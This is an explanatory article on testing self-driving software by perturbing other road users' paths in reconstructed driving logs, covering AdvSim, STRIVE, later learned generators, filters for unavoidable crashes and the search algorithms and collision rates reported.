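# Generating safety-critical scenarios by perturbing reconstructed driving logs

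## Recorded drives, reconstructed scenes and the search for failures

Perturbing reconstructed driving logs is a method of testing self-driving software in simulation. Engineers rebuild a recording of a real drive as an editable 3D scene, send another road user along a more dangerous path, and check whether the software still plans a safe course. A search program then tries many such paths and keeps the most harmful. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021), from Uber's self-driving unit and two Canadian universities, was the first paper to do this on thousands of recorded scenes.

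The *driving system* is the software under test. It covers everything from sensor input to planned path, and it controls the *ego vehicle*. Every other road user in the scene, such as a lorry, cyclist or pedestrian, is an *actor*, and the *perturbed actor* is the one whose path the engineers change. A *driving log* holds a drive's sensor data, the ego vehicle's motion and the actors' tracked positions, usually as a 3D box around each actor at each moment. Logs are short. AdvSim's last 25 seconds, and those released for the robotaxi company Waymo in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) last 20 seconds, with video from eight cameras at ten frames a second.

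### Why logs contain so few near-collisions

Most driving is uneventful. American police record about 2.1 crashes per million vehicle miles, or roughly one every 480,000 miles, according to federal figures in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). The rate is higher when lighter contacts are included. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate for human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco of one crash per 15,414 miles, or one per 85,027 miles counting only impacts at 5 mph or more. It cautions that the assumptions behind the estimate may overstate the risk.

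Near-misses would be as useful to a tester as crashes and are much more frequent, as *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) points out, but they are still rare in recorded drives. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) found 18,299 possible interactions between road users in nuScenes, a public collection of driving logs. Only 2.1% counted as safety-critical, and the part set aside for evaluation contained just 41 such pairs. Waymo has far more data, but the yield is no better. Xu and colleagues ran an automatic filter for unusual situations over 6,391,012 miles of logs, which left 6,888 miles. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or 0.03% of the total. Much of what they kept shows complicated intersections, debris on the road and encounters with pedestrians. Cut-ins, where another vehicle moves into the ego vehicle's lane, are one of eleven categories.

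One way to look for failures is to drive more. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a developer would need hundreds of millions of test miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. They thought this would take existing fleets tens or hundreds of years. That time estimate is now out of date. Waymo's figures for individual cities add up to about 220 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026, and the company reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than a human benchmark. But these results are averages over whatever situations the cars happened to meet, and they come from after the cars had begun to carry passengers, so they are a poor way to find out what the software does when another driver pulls in nine metres ahead.

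Staging dangerous situations also has limits, because someone has to drive the other car at many different gaps and speeds, then repeat the tests after a software change. In *Exiting the Simulation*, Chakra (2022) calls real-world testing across such edge cases prohibitively expensive and dangerous, which is the usual argument for simulation.

### What the driving system does and how to test it

In a driving system, perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, prediction estimates where each will go over the next few seconds, and planning picks a path for the ego vehicle. A controller converts the path into steering, throttle and brake. Errors in one stage can affect the stages after it. Chakra notes that a small mistake in perception can lead to a catastrophic one in planning, and that perception failures were behind many of the fatal accidents involving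 automated vehicles up to that time.

In a modular system, engineers build these stages separately, which makes a fault easier to trace. An *end-to-end planner* is a neural network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path. According to Xu and colleagues, research has recently shifted towards end-to-end planners because they scale better and need fewer human labels for the intermediate steps. Some hybrids are trained as a whole but still output detections and forecasts for engineers to inspect. An end-to-end planner may be unable to take a list of actor positions as input, so anyone testing it has to supply sensor data.

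Those data are camera images, LiDAR measurements or both. A LiDAR unit sends laser pulses in many directions and times their reflections to measure the distance in each direction. Together, these measurements form a cloud of 3D points. A pulse stops at the first solid surface it meets, so every car has a "shadow" behind it that contains no points. If the car moves, the shadow has to move with it.

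The simplest use of a log is to replay it to the driving system and note what the system would have done. This is an *open-loop test*, in which the system's plans don't affect the sensor data it receives next. AdvSim's tests were also open-loop, but they used altered data. The driving system received one second of LiDAR data and returned a five-second plan, which the researchers compared with the actors' movements. In a *closed-loop test*, the ego vehicle carries out the plan, and the simulator produces new sensor data from the vehicle's new position. *RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026), for example, lets the ego vehicle follow each plan for half a second before rendering new camera images and requesting the next plan, 32 times in a row. *Cam2Sim* (2026) offers both modes for the same recorded drive. Closed-loop testing is closer to real driving because the system can still brake later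 if it didn't at first, and early errors can grow.

To judge how close a scene came to a crash, researchers often use *time-to-collision* (TTC), the time until impact if both parties keep their present motion. For one car following another, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, give it as

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{X_L - X_F - l_L}{v_F - v_L}$$

where $X_L$ and $X_F$ are the positions of the leading and the following car, $l_L$ is the length of the leading car, and $v_L$ and $v_F$ are their speeds. The top line is the gap and the bottom line the closing speed, so the formula applies only while the follower is faster. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* lists angled approaches and lateral manoeuvres as weak points of time-based measures, and a cut-in is rather a good example of both. While the other car is still in its own lane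 the formula has nothing to work on. A moment later it applies, and the value may already be alarming.

### From a log to a scene with movable actors

A log contains only what the sensors recorded from one path, so a closed-loop test needs a *reconstructed scene*, a 3D model that can yield sensor data for new positions. Two common ways to build one are neural radiance fields and 3D Gaussian splatting. A neural radiance field is a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns the density and colour at that point. To compute a pixel, the renderer sends a ray through the scene, queries the network at points along it, and blends the colours, weighting each by its own opacity and by how much light the nearer points let through. Training adjusts the network until the computed images match the recorded ones. 3D Gaussian splatting represents the scene as many translucent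 ellipsoids, called Gaussians, each with its own position, shape, colour and opacity, and it renders faster. With either method, the builders model the actors separately from the background. *UniSim* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) fits one representation to the static street and another to each tracked vehicle, in coordinates that move with the vehicle's box. The log supplies the box's position at every moment, and changing those positions changes the car's path in both the camera images and the LiDAR data. The log has no data for any side of the car that the sensors never faced.

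### One cut-in from start to finish

Suppose a log shows an ego vehicle travelling at 25 metres per second on a motorway, with a saloon 15 metres ahead in the next lane travelling at 22 metres per second. In the recording, the saloon stays in its lane and the ego vehicle passes it.

The program first chooses the actor. Simple rules are enough, such as taking the closest vehicle that could reach the ego vehicle's path, and the saloon qualifies. The program then alters the saloon's steering and acceleration from moment to moment so that the car drifts across the lane line. It discards versions that no real car could drive or that run into other traffic. AdvSim also discards any version that hits the ego vehicle on its originally recorded path, so at least one safe response always exists.

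The sensor data still show the saloon in the next lane, so the simulator removes it from there, fills in the road it used to hide, draws it in its new position and deletes whatever it now covers. The driving system runs on the edited data as it would on any other input, with no indication of which car was moved.

The program then scores each run for danger. Suppose the saloon enters the lane 15 metres ahead at its old speed. The closing speed is 3 metres per second and the time-to-collision is 5 seconds, so the driving system eases off and the score is low. The search algorithm uses that result to propose a more dangerous variation, in which the saloon slows to 19 metres per second and moves over when the gap has shrunk to 9 metres. This cuts the time-to-collision to 1.5 seconds. If the driving system detects the saloon late, or predicts that it will stay in its lane, the planned path may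 end in a collision and the score rises sharply. The program tries further variations until it has used its allotted runs, and keeps the most dangerous.

Ding and colleagues formulate this kind of task as finding the parameters of the scenario $x$ that maximise the expected value of $g(F(x))$, where $F$ is the driving system and $g$ measures risk. Because the objective depends on $F$, every attempt requires a full run of the driving system, and the resulting scenarios exploit the weaknesses of that particular system.

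### What came before AdvSim

None of the individual steps was new in 2021. In industry, according to Wang and colleagues, experts usually wrote a set of scenarios by hand, each with one or two actors of interest, and a program varied the starting positions and speeds. This method works for a simple cut-in but does badly on merges and left turns through dense traffic. It is also labor-intensive and tends to miss failures nobody thought of. Ding and colleagues mention that Waymo randomly varied parameters of recorded situations to reconstruct more fatal crashes.

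Other researchers had automated the search, but mostly to test the planner alone. Klischat and Althoff used evolutionary algorithms in 2019, for instance, and Chen and Li studied lane changes in 2020. Both studies gave the planner the true positions of all actors. Each run therefore takes little compute, but the search can't find accidents caused by faulty or incomplete perception. In one AdvSim scenario, the planned path runs into two pedestrians at a crossroads who were hidden from the sensors. A planner tested the earlier way would have had their positions.

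A third group did include perception, by searching in CARLA, an open simulator built on a game engine. In 2019, Abeysirigoonawardena, Shkurti and Dudek did so in two scenes for a system that drove from camera images. People have to model game-engine worlds by hand, and Yang and colleagues criticize the cost, the limited variety of streets and vehicles, and sensor data so unrealistic that a driving system needs substantial adaptation to use it.

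AdvSim combined real logs with simulated LiDAR data, so that object detection, forecasting and planning all ran on every attempt. It started from 5,000 logs and produced more than 4,000 scenarios, whereas the earlier searches in Wang and colleagues' comparison covered one or two scenes each. All four driving systems in the test collided more often in the AdvSim scenarios. Those systems are now outdated, but a recent end-to-end planner still collided frequently in closed-loop tests that Zhao and colleagues published in September 2026.

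### Whose failure is it, and would it happen on a road?

How often the planner collided depended heavily on how one car was rendered. Zhao and colleagues put the planner through 54 simulated encounters, with the perturbed actor following the same programmed motion each time. When they rebuilt the actor directly from the log, its unseen sides were missing or distorted, errors known as *rendering artifacts*, and 12 of the 54 runs ended without a collision. When they replaced it with a complete 3D model generated from a single logged image of the same car, 34 runs ended without a collision. A failure that would not occur with real sensor data is a *false failure*, so blaming the driving system for a collision requires knowing whether it reacted to the danger or to a badly rendered car. The experiment does not show which figure is closer to the truth, because it did not include the same encounters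 with real sensors.

Even a failure that is the driving system's fault may matter little if the situation never arises. A search for maximum harm can stray far from how people drive, and Ding and colleagues warn that a badly chosen measure of risk produces scenarios that are either trivial or too rare to occur in the real world. Limits on steering and acceleration help rule out motions a car can't make, but do much less to rule out behavior that is unlikely from a driver. Wang and colleagues tested whether scenarios transferred between driving systems, not whether they would arise on real roads. They took the scenarios that had defeated one system and ran them on the other three, all of them running on simulated LiDAR data.

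## Giving a recorded road user a new trajectory

AdvSim and many later methods change a recorded car's steering and acceleration, then compute its new positions from those. They do this because simply shifting the car's logged 3D boxes sideways to make it cut in could make it slide across the lane line while still pointing straight ahead.

### The bicycle model and AdvSim's feasible set

The standard tool is the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that neither slips sideways. Wang and colleagues describe a car at each time step by the position of its centre $(x, y)$, its heading $\theta$, its speed $v$, its acceleration $a$ and the curvature $\kappa$ of its path, which is one divided by the radius of the turn. The motion then follows from

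$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = v\kappa, \qquad \dot{v} = a$$

A program only has to choose the acceleration $a$ and the rate at which the path's curvature $\kappa$ changes. The car moves in the direction it is pointing and can turn only while it is moving. At speed $v$, its sideways acceleration is $v^2\kappa$. The model doesn't include tyres or suspension, so it would allow a hairpin bend at motorway speed unless the engineers set limits.

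AdvSim's perturbation combines a change to the actor's starting state $s_0$ with a pair of control values for every step:

$$\delta = \{\Delta s_0,\ (a_0, \dot{\kappa}_0),\ \ldots,\ (a_{T-1}, \dot{\kappa}_{T-1})\}$$

AdvSim, by Wang and colleagues, limits acceleration and braking to 2 m/s², sideways acceleration to 3 m/s² and curvature to 0.2 per metre, which is a turn of 5 metres' radius. It also limits how fast the curvature can change. Above about 4 m/s the sideways limit is tighter than the curvature limit, and at 10 m/s it rules out any turn with a radius under 33 metres. Hard braking on a dry road reaches 7 or 8 m/s², so AdvSim can't make the car ahead perform an emergency stop. The limits on changes to the starting state are much looser, at 5 metres in each direction, 5 m/s in speed and 45 degrees in heading. Five metres is more than the width of a lane, so the actor may start in a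 different lane from the one in the log.

Many combinations within these limits still put the car off the road or into another vehicle. Before the search begins, the program therefore draws 200,000 random trajectories for the chosen actor. It deletes any that leave the road, hit another actor, or hit the ego vehicle on its recorded path at any point in the six-second scene. If fewer than 100 survive, it moves on to the next-closest actor. During the search, the program runs each proposed perturbation through the bicycle model and projects the result onto the feasible set by replacing it with the nearest surviving trajectory. Every path in the test has therefore passed the checks, but the search can only return paths from the original sample, so it will miss the most dangerous cut-in if that lies between two samples.

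### A cut-in in numbers

Take an ego vehicle travelling at 10 m/s and an actor in the next lane whose centre is 10 metres ahead. The actor drives at 7.5 m/s and moves 3.5 metres sideways in 4 seconds, into the ego vehicle's lane. Assume that both cars are 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. A smooth lane change with $D = 3.5$ m and $T = 4$ s is

$$y(t) = D\left(\frac{t}{T} - \frac{1}{2\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi t}{T}\right)$$

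The sideways acceleration peaks at $2\pi D/T^2$, or 1.37 m/s², less than half of AdvSim's limit, so the manoeuvre is within the range of ordinary driving.

For the cars to touch, they must overlap both across the road and along it. Their widths overlap once the actor has moved 1.7 metres, after 1.97 seconds. The gap between the bumpers starts at 5.5 metres and closes at 2.5 m/s, so it reaches zero after 2.2 seconds, when the front of the ego vehicle hits the rear corner of the actor. (This treats the cars as rectangles parallel to the road. The actor actually turns by up to about 13 degrees, which delays contact by about 0.04 seconds.)

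To avoid contact by braking, the ego vehicle has to shed the 2.5 m/s difference before the gap runs out. If it starts braking at time $t_b$, it needs a steady deceleration of

$$b = \frac{2.5^2}{2\,(5.5 - 2.5\,t_b)}$$

| Braking starts | Gap left | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 5.5 m | 0.57 m/s² |
| After 1.0 s | 3.0 m | 1.04 m/s² |
| After 1.45 s, as the actor's side reaches the lane line | 1.9 m | 1.7 m/s² |
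| After 1.95 s | 0.6 m | 5.0 m/s² |
| After 2.2 s | None | Contact |

With no delay, lifting off the accelerator might be enough to avoid the collision. With a one-second delay, the driving system can still stop easily, but by then the actor has moved only 32 centimetres sideways, and a cautious observer might not yet call it a lane change. A system that responds half a second after the actor reaches the line must brake hard, and one that responds three quarters of a second after will crash. Whether this collision was avoidable depends mostly on when the danger became visible and how much time the system is given to respond.

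### How much the recorded path proves

AdvSim checks whether the ego vehicle would avoid a collision by repeating the human driver's recorded actions at the same moments, so the check involves no reaction time. If those actions avoid a collision, a collision-free path exists. In an open-loop test, the ego vehicle follows the recorded path until the moment of planning, so the collision-free path is still available then. A plan that ends in a collision is therefore worse than at least one physically possible alternative.

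The check wrongly discards some scenarios in which the ego vehicle could avoid a crash. If the driver in the log held a steady 10 m/s, the cut-in above would hit the recorded path and AdvSim would discard it, even though braking gently after a full second would prevent the crash. Many ordinary cut-ins are like this because they require the ego vehicle to do something it didn't do in the log.

It is also too lenient. Suppose the human driver was slowing at 0.6 m/s² from the first moment, perhaps for a junction. The recorded path then misses the actor by about 30 centimetres, so the scenario is kept. But that driver braked before there was any sign of the cut-in. A driving system with no reason to slow down beforehand could respond promptly to the first clear sign of a lane change and still crash. The recorded path shows that a driver who knew about the cut-in in advance could have avoided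 the collision, but not that the driving system could have.

Two further gaps come from the other road users. In AdvSim, the unperturbed actors follow fixed paths whatever the ego vehicle does. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the system changes lane to avoid a reversing bus and another vehicle hits it from behind. A real driver might have braked. The recorded path also doesn't help with actors that the sensors can't see, such as the hidden pedestrians in the crossroads scene. In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle also soon leaves the recorded path, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

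UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses models of a competent and careful human driver to classify cut-ins as preventable or unpreventable. The classification accounts for a human response, though the modeled driver only brakes and never swerves.

### Templates and planned conflicts

The simplest alternative to searching over steering and acceleration is to use a template, an older industry practice in which someone writes a scenario by hand and varies its details. NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark, has templates for stationary, frontal and side encounters and varies them with random jitter. Every driving system can then face the same tests, which makes their scores comparable. However, even a little jitter can change what a template tests. If the actor in the example starts 9 metres ahead instead of 10, the front of the ego vehicle is already alongside the actor when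 their widths overlap, and the rear-end collision becomes a sideswipe.

A planned route gives more variety. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) first picks a crash point 5 to 15 seconds ahead on the ego vehicle's recorded path. It then picks a starting position for the actor elsewhere on the drivable area and searches for a route between the two with Hybrid A\*. This algorithm builds a route from short arcs that a car can drive, always extending the partial route with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost to the goal. Varying the actor's heading at the end of the route produces crossing and head-on encounters. The program leaves out collisions from behind because they don't call for an evasive response from the ego vehicle.

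The program then times the actor, moving at 15 to 30 km/h, to reach the chosen point at about the same moment as the ego vehicle. If it finds no drivable route for the actor, it can place the actor in the ego vehicle's way as a stationary obstacle. The ego vehicle's recorded path now leads to a collision by design, whereas AdvSim requires that path to stay free of collisions. The program therefore has to construct an escape. It either uses Hybrid A\* again to plan a detour that leaves the recorded route about 25 metres before the conflict and rejoins it afterwards, or keeps the ego vehicle on the route and has it brake, with a reaction threshold of 15 metres. In a head-on encounter with a moving actor, the ego vehicle has to steer away, and the program rejects the scene if it finds no way to do so.

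The escape is more informative than a recorded path because it starts at a stated distance before the conflict. It is more demanding at higher speeds. Stopping in 15 metres requires a deceleration of 3.3 m/s² from 10 m/s and 7.5 m/s² from 15 m/s, before any safety margin. Theocharous and colleagues acknowledge that Hybrid A\* does not model full vehicle dynamics, comfort or human driving style.

The method found a route for the actor in 979 of 1,060 attempts across 53 reconstructed scenes. The researchers selected 259 of these routes for variety, and 188 of those passed later checks on geometry and image quality. They use the resulting scenes mainly for training, with the escape as the correct answer. The method does not search for conflicts tailored to a particular driving system, so a route that leads to a crash when the ego vehicle follows its recorded path may pose no difficulty for a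 system that looks ahead.

### Learned models of traffic

Neither the bicycle model nor a route planner contains any information about how people drive. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion et al., 2021) addresses this with STRIVE, a method that trains a neural network on recorded traffic to represent each vehicle's possible futures as a short list of numbers, the latent vector $z$. One part of the network, the prior, estimates how likely each $z$ is, given the map and the last 2 seconds of motion. Another part predicts accelerations from the vectors of all vehicles, and the bicycle model converts these into 6 seconds of motion. The resulting driving is ordinary when $z$ is likely and becomes odd when $z$ is unlikely, though a car could still perform it.

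To create danger, STRIVE adjusts the latent vectors of all the other vehicles until one of them hits the ego vehicle. It doesn't pick the perturbed actor in advance. A penalty keeps the behaviour plausible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma^i \log p(z^i \mid X, \mathcal{M})$$

Here $N$ is the number of vehicles, $X$ is their past motion, $\mathcal{M}$ is the map and $\gamma^i$ is a weight that drops towards zero for the vehicle closest to colliding. Rempe and colleagues found this necessary because the training data contain no collisions, and a strong penalty made it difficult for any vehicle to cause one. The vehicle that causes the crash is therefore the one least constrained to behave like a human driver. The surrounding traffic stays plausible, but there is weaker evidence that this vehicle does.

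The perturbed actor also benefits somewhat from the learned model. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with an AdvSim-like baseline that optimises one car's acceleration profile through the bicycle model. In scenes where both methods caused a crash, the colliding car's average acceleration was 0.98 m/s² with STRIVE and 2.00 m/s² with the baseline, and it left the drivable area in 10.8% and 16.5% of scenes respectively. The ego vehicle replayed the log in this comparison, so AdvSim's own rule would have excluded all of these crashes. The result therefore supports using the learned model over the bicycle model alone, but it is little evidence about AdvSim as a whole.

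Most of the newer generators still use a learned prior but change the kind of model. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a trajectory remains, and a program can guide each step toward a dangerous result. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, describes how SAFE-SIM does this with a score that combines several terms. One rewards a collision with the ego vehicle, two control relative speed and time-to-collision, and others keep the remaining traffic from colliding and the perturbed actor on its route. An engineer can adjust these terms to shape the collision, whereas STRIVE produces whatever collision its optimisation reaches. *CrashDiffuser* (2026) takes the desired contact (head, rear or side) as an input. It also replans the actor's path as the scene unfolds, so a driving system that swerves early doesn't automatically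 avoid the collision.

Repeated denoising is slow and lets small errors build up, so *RiskFlow* (2026) generates trajectories in one step. *Adv-BMT* (2025) samples a collision as the last frame, predicts the actor's approach backwards in time, and then applies rules to remove unrealistic motion.

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats driving somewhat like text. A network trained on recorded traffic predicts each vehicle's next "token", a pair of acceleration and turning rate from a 63-by-63 vocabulary. The perturbed actor is limited to the 20 most probable tokens, and the program picks the one that brings it closest to the ego vehicle. Unlike STRIVE, this holds the dangerous car to the prior as well. The perturbed actor hit the replayed ego vehicle in 20.3% of scenes with 10 tokens, 76.1% with 20 and 79.4% with 50, but going from 20 to 50 tripled the mismatch between the actor's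 speeds and those in the logs. At least in this setup, a large share of the collisions required only fairly ordinary driving.

All of these methods still depend on how the logged scene begins. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ego vehicle never moves in 20.44% of the recorded clips in Waymo's open motion dataset, and that 30.39% of the opening frames have no road user within 10 metres. Changing a trajectory achieves little in such a scene. The paper's model generates the opening positions, which produces more encounters but weakens the link to a real recording.

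Other work aims for realistic reactions rather than harm. *Making the World React Realistically* (Hu, Chang et al., 2026) trains the surrounding cars to imitate recorded drivers, then adjusts them while an end-to-end planner drives from rendered images. The adjustment rewards interactions whose distributions of time-to-collision, peak acceleration and final relative speed match those in the logs. This method would address problems caused by AdvSim's fixed paths, such as a vehicle failing to brake behind the ego vehicle.

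### Filtering out crashes that nobody could avoid

If a generator allows collisions with the ego vehicle's recorded path, it needs another way to tell difficult scenes from ones with no solution. STRIVE runs a second optimisation that keeps the other vehicles on their dangerous trajectories and searches for a plausible ego trajectory that avoids a collision. If it finds none, it discards the scene. It found a solution for 86.8% of the crashes it had caused for a simple rule-based planner, and for 82.4% of those with a replayed ego vehicle. Collisions from behind were the most likely to have no solution, probably because the car in front can do little about a driver who doesn't brake.

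The solutions also revealed a design fault in that planner: it couldn't change lanes, so it couldn't escape most head-on encounters, though a vehicle able to steer around the oncoming car often could. However, the optimisation uses the scene's whole future to find an escape, so a solution may depend on the ego vehicle moving before the danger appears. AdvSim's recorded path has the same weakness. A failed optimisation also doesn't prove that no escape exists.

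Later filters work while the scene is being built. *FREA* (2024) limits how aggressive an actor may be by the tested vehicle's largest feasible region, the set of situations from which some way of driving still avoids a crash. Cui and colleagues use the same region, which they define through

$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\max_{t} h(s_t)$$

The function $h$ is negative while the two cars are more than 0.3 metres apart and positive otherwise. The maximum selects the worst moment of a drive, and the minimum selects the best possible driving policy $\pi$. The ego vehicle can escape from any situation $s$ in the region where $V^*(s)$ is zero or less. In the cut-in example, this region would end shortly before 2.2 seconds if braking were the only option. Computing $V^*$ exactly would mean trying every policy, so Cui and colleagues train a network to estimate it from 300,000 simulated interactions. At each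 step, the perturbed actor moves as close as it can without pushing the ego vehicle out of the region.

Cui and colleagues test the result with Diffusion Planner, a learned planner that reacts to the traffic. On Waymo's dataset, it got through 86.5% of the filtered scenes, compared with 52.7% without the filter, 54.9% with SAFE-SIM and 32.4% with Adv-BMT. The filter therefore removes many scenes that this planner couldn't handle. Cui and colleagues also call most of Adv-BMT's collisions theoretically unavoidable, which doesn't follow, because a better planner might have avoided some of them. The same planner also drove the ego vehicle in part of the data that trained the filter, so the comparison may favour their method. A filter that relies too much on what current planners can do will also remove solvable scenes that testers could have used to find a weakness.

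*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) tests this more directly by putting an expert controller in the ego vehicle and checking whether it gets through the scenario in closed loop. This is a more relevant test than having an optimiser find an escape in a finished recording, because the controller has to find one while driving. The result is weaker evidence if the expert can observe more than the vehicle's sensors could. For example, if it reads every actor's true position from the simulator, it may brake for a car that the cameras can't yet see behind a lorry.

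## Searching for the trajectories that make the driving system fail

AdvSim treats the driving system as a black box. The search program can feed the system sensor data and read the resulting plan, but it has no access to the calculations in between, so it works by trial and error. Each trial took about 3 seconds on a graphics processor (GPU) in AdvSim's tests, so the search time depends heavily on how the program chooses what to try next.

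### AdvSim's loss and query loop

Wang and colleagues score each trial with an adversarial loss, which the search tries to make as large as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \ell_{\text{IL}}(\tau_h, \tau_0) + \sum_t \ell^t_{\text{col}} + \sum_t c^t_o$$

Here $\tau_0$ is the driving system's plan and $\tau_h$ is the path the human drove in the log. The term $\ell_{\text{IL}}$ measures how far apart they are, $\ell^t_{\text{col}}$ is a cost for collisions at time $t$, and $c^t_o$ covers lane violations, hard acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

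The penalty for leaving the human path is debatable, because steering around a car that cuts in raises the loss even when steering is sensible. AdvSim only allows perturbations that keep the human path free of collisions, so leaving it is never strictly necessary, but a careful driver might still want more room.

The program picks an actor and samples its feasible trajectories before the search starts. It then repeats five steps for a fixed number of queries:

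1. Propose a perturbation, using the results of all earlier queries.
2. Run it through the bicycle model and replace the result with the nearest feasible trajectory.
3. Edit the LiDAR data to match.
4. Run the driving system on the edited data and read its plan.
5. Compute the loss and store it with the trajectory.

At the end, the program keeps the trajectory with the highest loss, whether or not it caused a collision. The search algorithms that Wang and colleagues compare differ only in how they propose the next perturbation.

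### One iteration with numbers

Their main experiments use Bayesian optimisation, a common choice when each evaluation requires an expensive simulation, as *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) explains. The algorithm fits a statistical model, here a Gaussian process, to the losses measured so far. For any untried perturbation $\delta$, the model gives a predicted loss $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$, which is larger when the program has tried nothing similar. The next query is the perturbation with the highest value of

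$$\alpha(\delta) = \mu(\delta) + \beta\,\sigma(\delta)$$

AdvSim sets $\beta$ to 3 and allows 75 queries per scene, using the first 20 to get the model started.

Suppose the program has finished those 20 queries on a scene with a possible cut-in, and the highest loss so far is 6.0. These are three of the many candidates for query 21, with invented numbers:

| Candidate | $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | $\mu + 3\sigma$ |
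|---|---|---|---|
| Like the best so far, but crossing the lane line slightly earlier | 6.1 | 0.3 | 7.0 |
| Braking first, then cutting in | 4.0 | 1.8 | 9.4 |
| Cutting in late at constant speed | 3.0 | 0.8 | 5.4 |

The program chooses the braking cut-in. Its predicted loss is lower than the first candidate's, but the program has tried nothing like it, so the true loss could be much higher.

Suppose the system's plan is then 0.1, 0.4, 1.0, 1.6 and 2.2 metres from the human path at seconds one to five. The smooth L1 distance takes half the square of each gap up to a metre and subtracts half a metre from larger ones. The five results add up to about 3.4. If the ego vehicle also overlaps the braking car at five seconds, and the penalty for that is 4, the total loss is 7.4, a new maximum. The program refits its model, which now predicts higher losses for braking cut-ins, and query 22 will probably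 be a variation on this one.

### Collision rates

Wang and colleagues tested the search on 409 validation scenes of 6 seconds each. To choose scenes with potential for conflict, they sampled many possible ego trajectories for each log and kept the six seconds in which the largest share of these trajectories would have hit another actor. The test was open-loop, and the driving system received 1 second of LiDAR data and produced a 5-second plan.

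Of the four systems, IL is a network that copies human driving and outputs a path directly. NMP predicts a penalty for driving through each location. PLT is a modular system whose planner weighs a set of safety penalties, and P3 predicts which parts of the road other actors will occupy. The search perturbed one vehicle per scene.

| System | Collision within 5 s, original | Within 5 s, perturbed | Within 3 s, original | Within 3 s, perturbed |
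|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL | 20.4% | 25.2% | 5.7% | 8.9% |
| NMP | 14.5% | 42.2% | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| PLT | 12.1% | 31.6% | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| P3 | 8.5% | 32.0% | 0.8% | 3.9% |

Wang and colleagues describe the average five-second collision rate of 32.8% as "over 200% more" than on the original scenes, but it is about 136% more than the original average of 13.9%. Collisions within three seconds rose by about 210%, which may be the source of the phrase.

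Most of the collisions come late in the plan, with nearly nine in ten of P3's in the last two seconds. A real system would have replanned many times by then, so the results show that the plans were flawed, but not that the car would have crashed.

P3 collides in 8.5% of the original scenes, although the human driver got through them. Wang and colleagues don't analyse these collisions, but several features of the test are likely reasons. The scenes are unusually full of conflicts, and the system has to commit to five seconds of driving after one second of data. The other actors also follow fixed paths, so they can't react when P3 drives differently from the human. P3's plans for the original scenes ended 4.74 metres from the human's position on average, about the length of a car. If the ego vehicle falls that far behind in dense traffic, the car following it in the log may drive into it.

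The same thing can happen in the perturbed scenes, so the search isn't responsible for every collision there. P3's rate corresponds to about 35 of the 409 original scenes and 131 of the perturbed ones. The count also includes collisions with actors whose paths the search didn't change. Some of these are useful discoveries, such as those with pedestrians hidden from PLT at a crossroads, but others may happen only because the traffic can't react.

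Perception also got worse. NMP's average precision in detecting vehicles, scored out of 100, fell from 81.7 to 72.7, and PLT's fell from 83.5 to 75.2. P3's equivalent score fell only from 64.9 to 63.2, although its collision rate nearly quadrupled. These scores average over all vehicles in view, so a serious error about the one car that matters could barely change them. It is also unclear from the scores whether they fell because the scenes were harder or because the LiDAR data was less realistic.

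Newer planners are still vulnerable to this kind of attack. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) searched for attacks on two end-to-end planners from 2025. SparseDrive hit the perturbed actor in 32 of 50 generated scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26 of 50. These rates aren't comparable with AdvSim's because the scenes and the selection differ.

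### Which costs produce collisions

To see which parts of the loss mattered, Wang and colleagues repeated the search on P3 with different combinations. The collision cost mattered most, giving a collision rate of 30.6% on its own. Adding the distance from the human path gave 32.0%, and using all three costs gave 29.5%. The highest and lowest rates differ by only about ten scenes, and the paper reports no repeated runs, so the combinations are hard to rank. The main results use the collision cost and the distance from the human path, without the comfort and rule costs.

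The other costs did little to produce collisions by themselves. Distance from the human path gave a collision rate of 14.8%, while comfort and traffic rules gave 9.0%, barely above the original 8.5%. These costs did produce other bad driving, such as plans that strayed further from the human path or had higher sideways acceleration.

An older objective, which only minimises the distance between the perturbed actor and the ego vehicle, gave 13.5%. One plausible reason is that an actor can stay close by driving alongside without causing a crash.

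### How AdvSim's search algorithms compare

The alternatives to Bayesian optimisation choose their next query in simpler ways. Genetic search keeps a population of 32 trajectories, copies the more harmful ones with random changes, and repeats this for 50 generations. AdvSim's "random search" is a greedy method that changes one component of the perturbation at a time, keeps the change if the loss rises, and otherwise moves in the opposite direction. NES and Bandit-TD make small changes in several directions to estimate which one increases the loss fastest.

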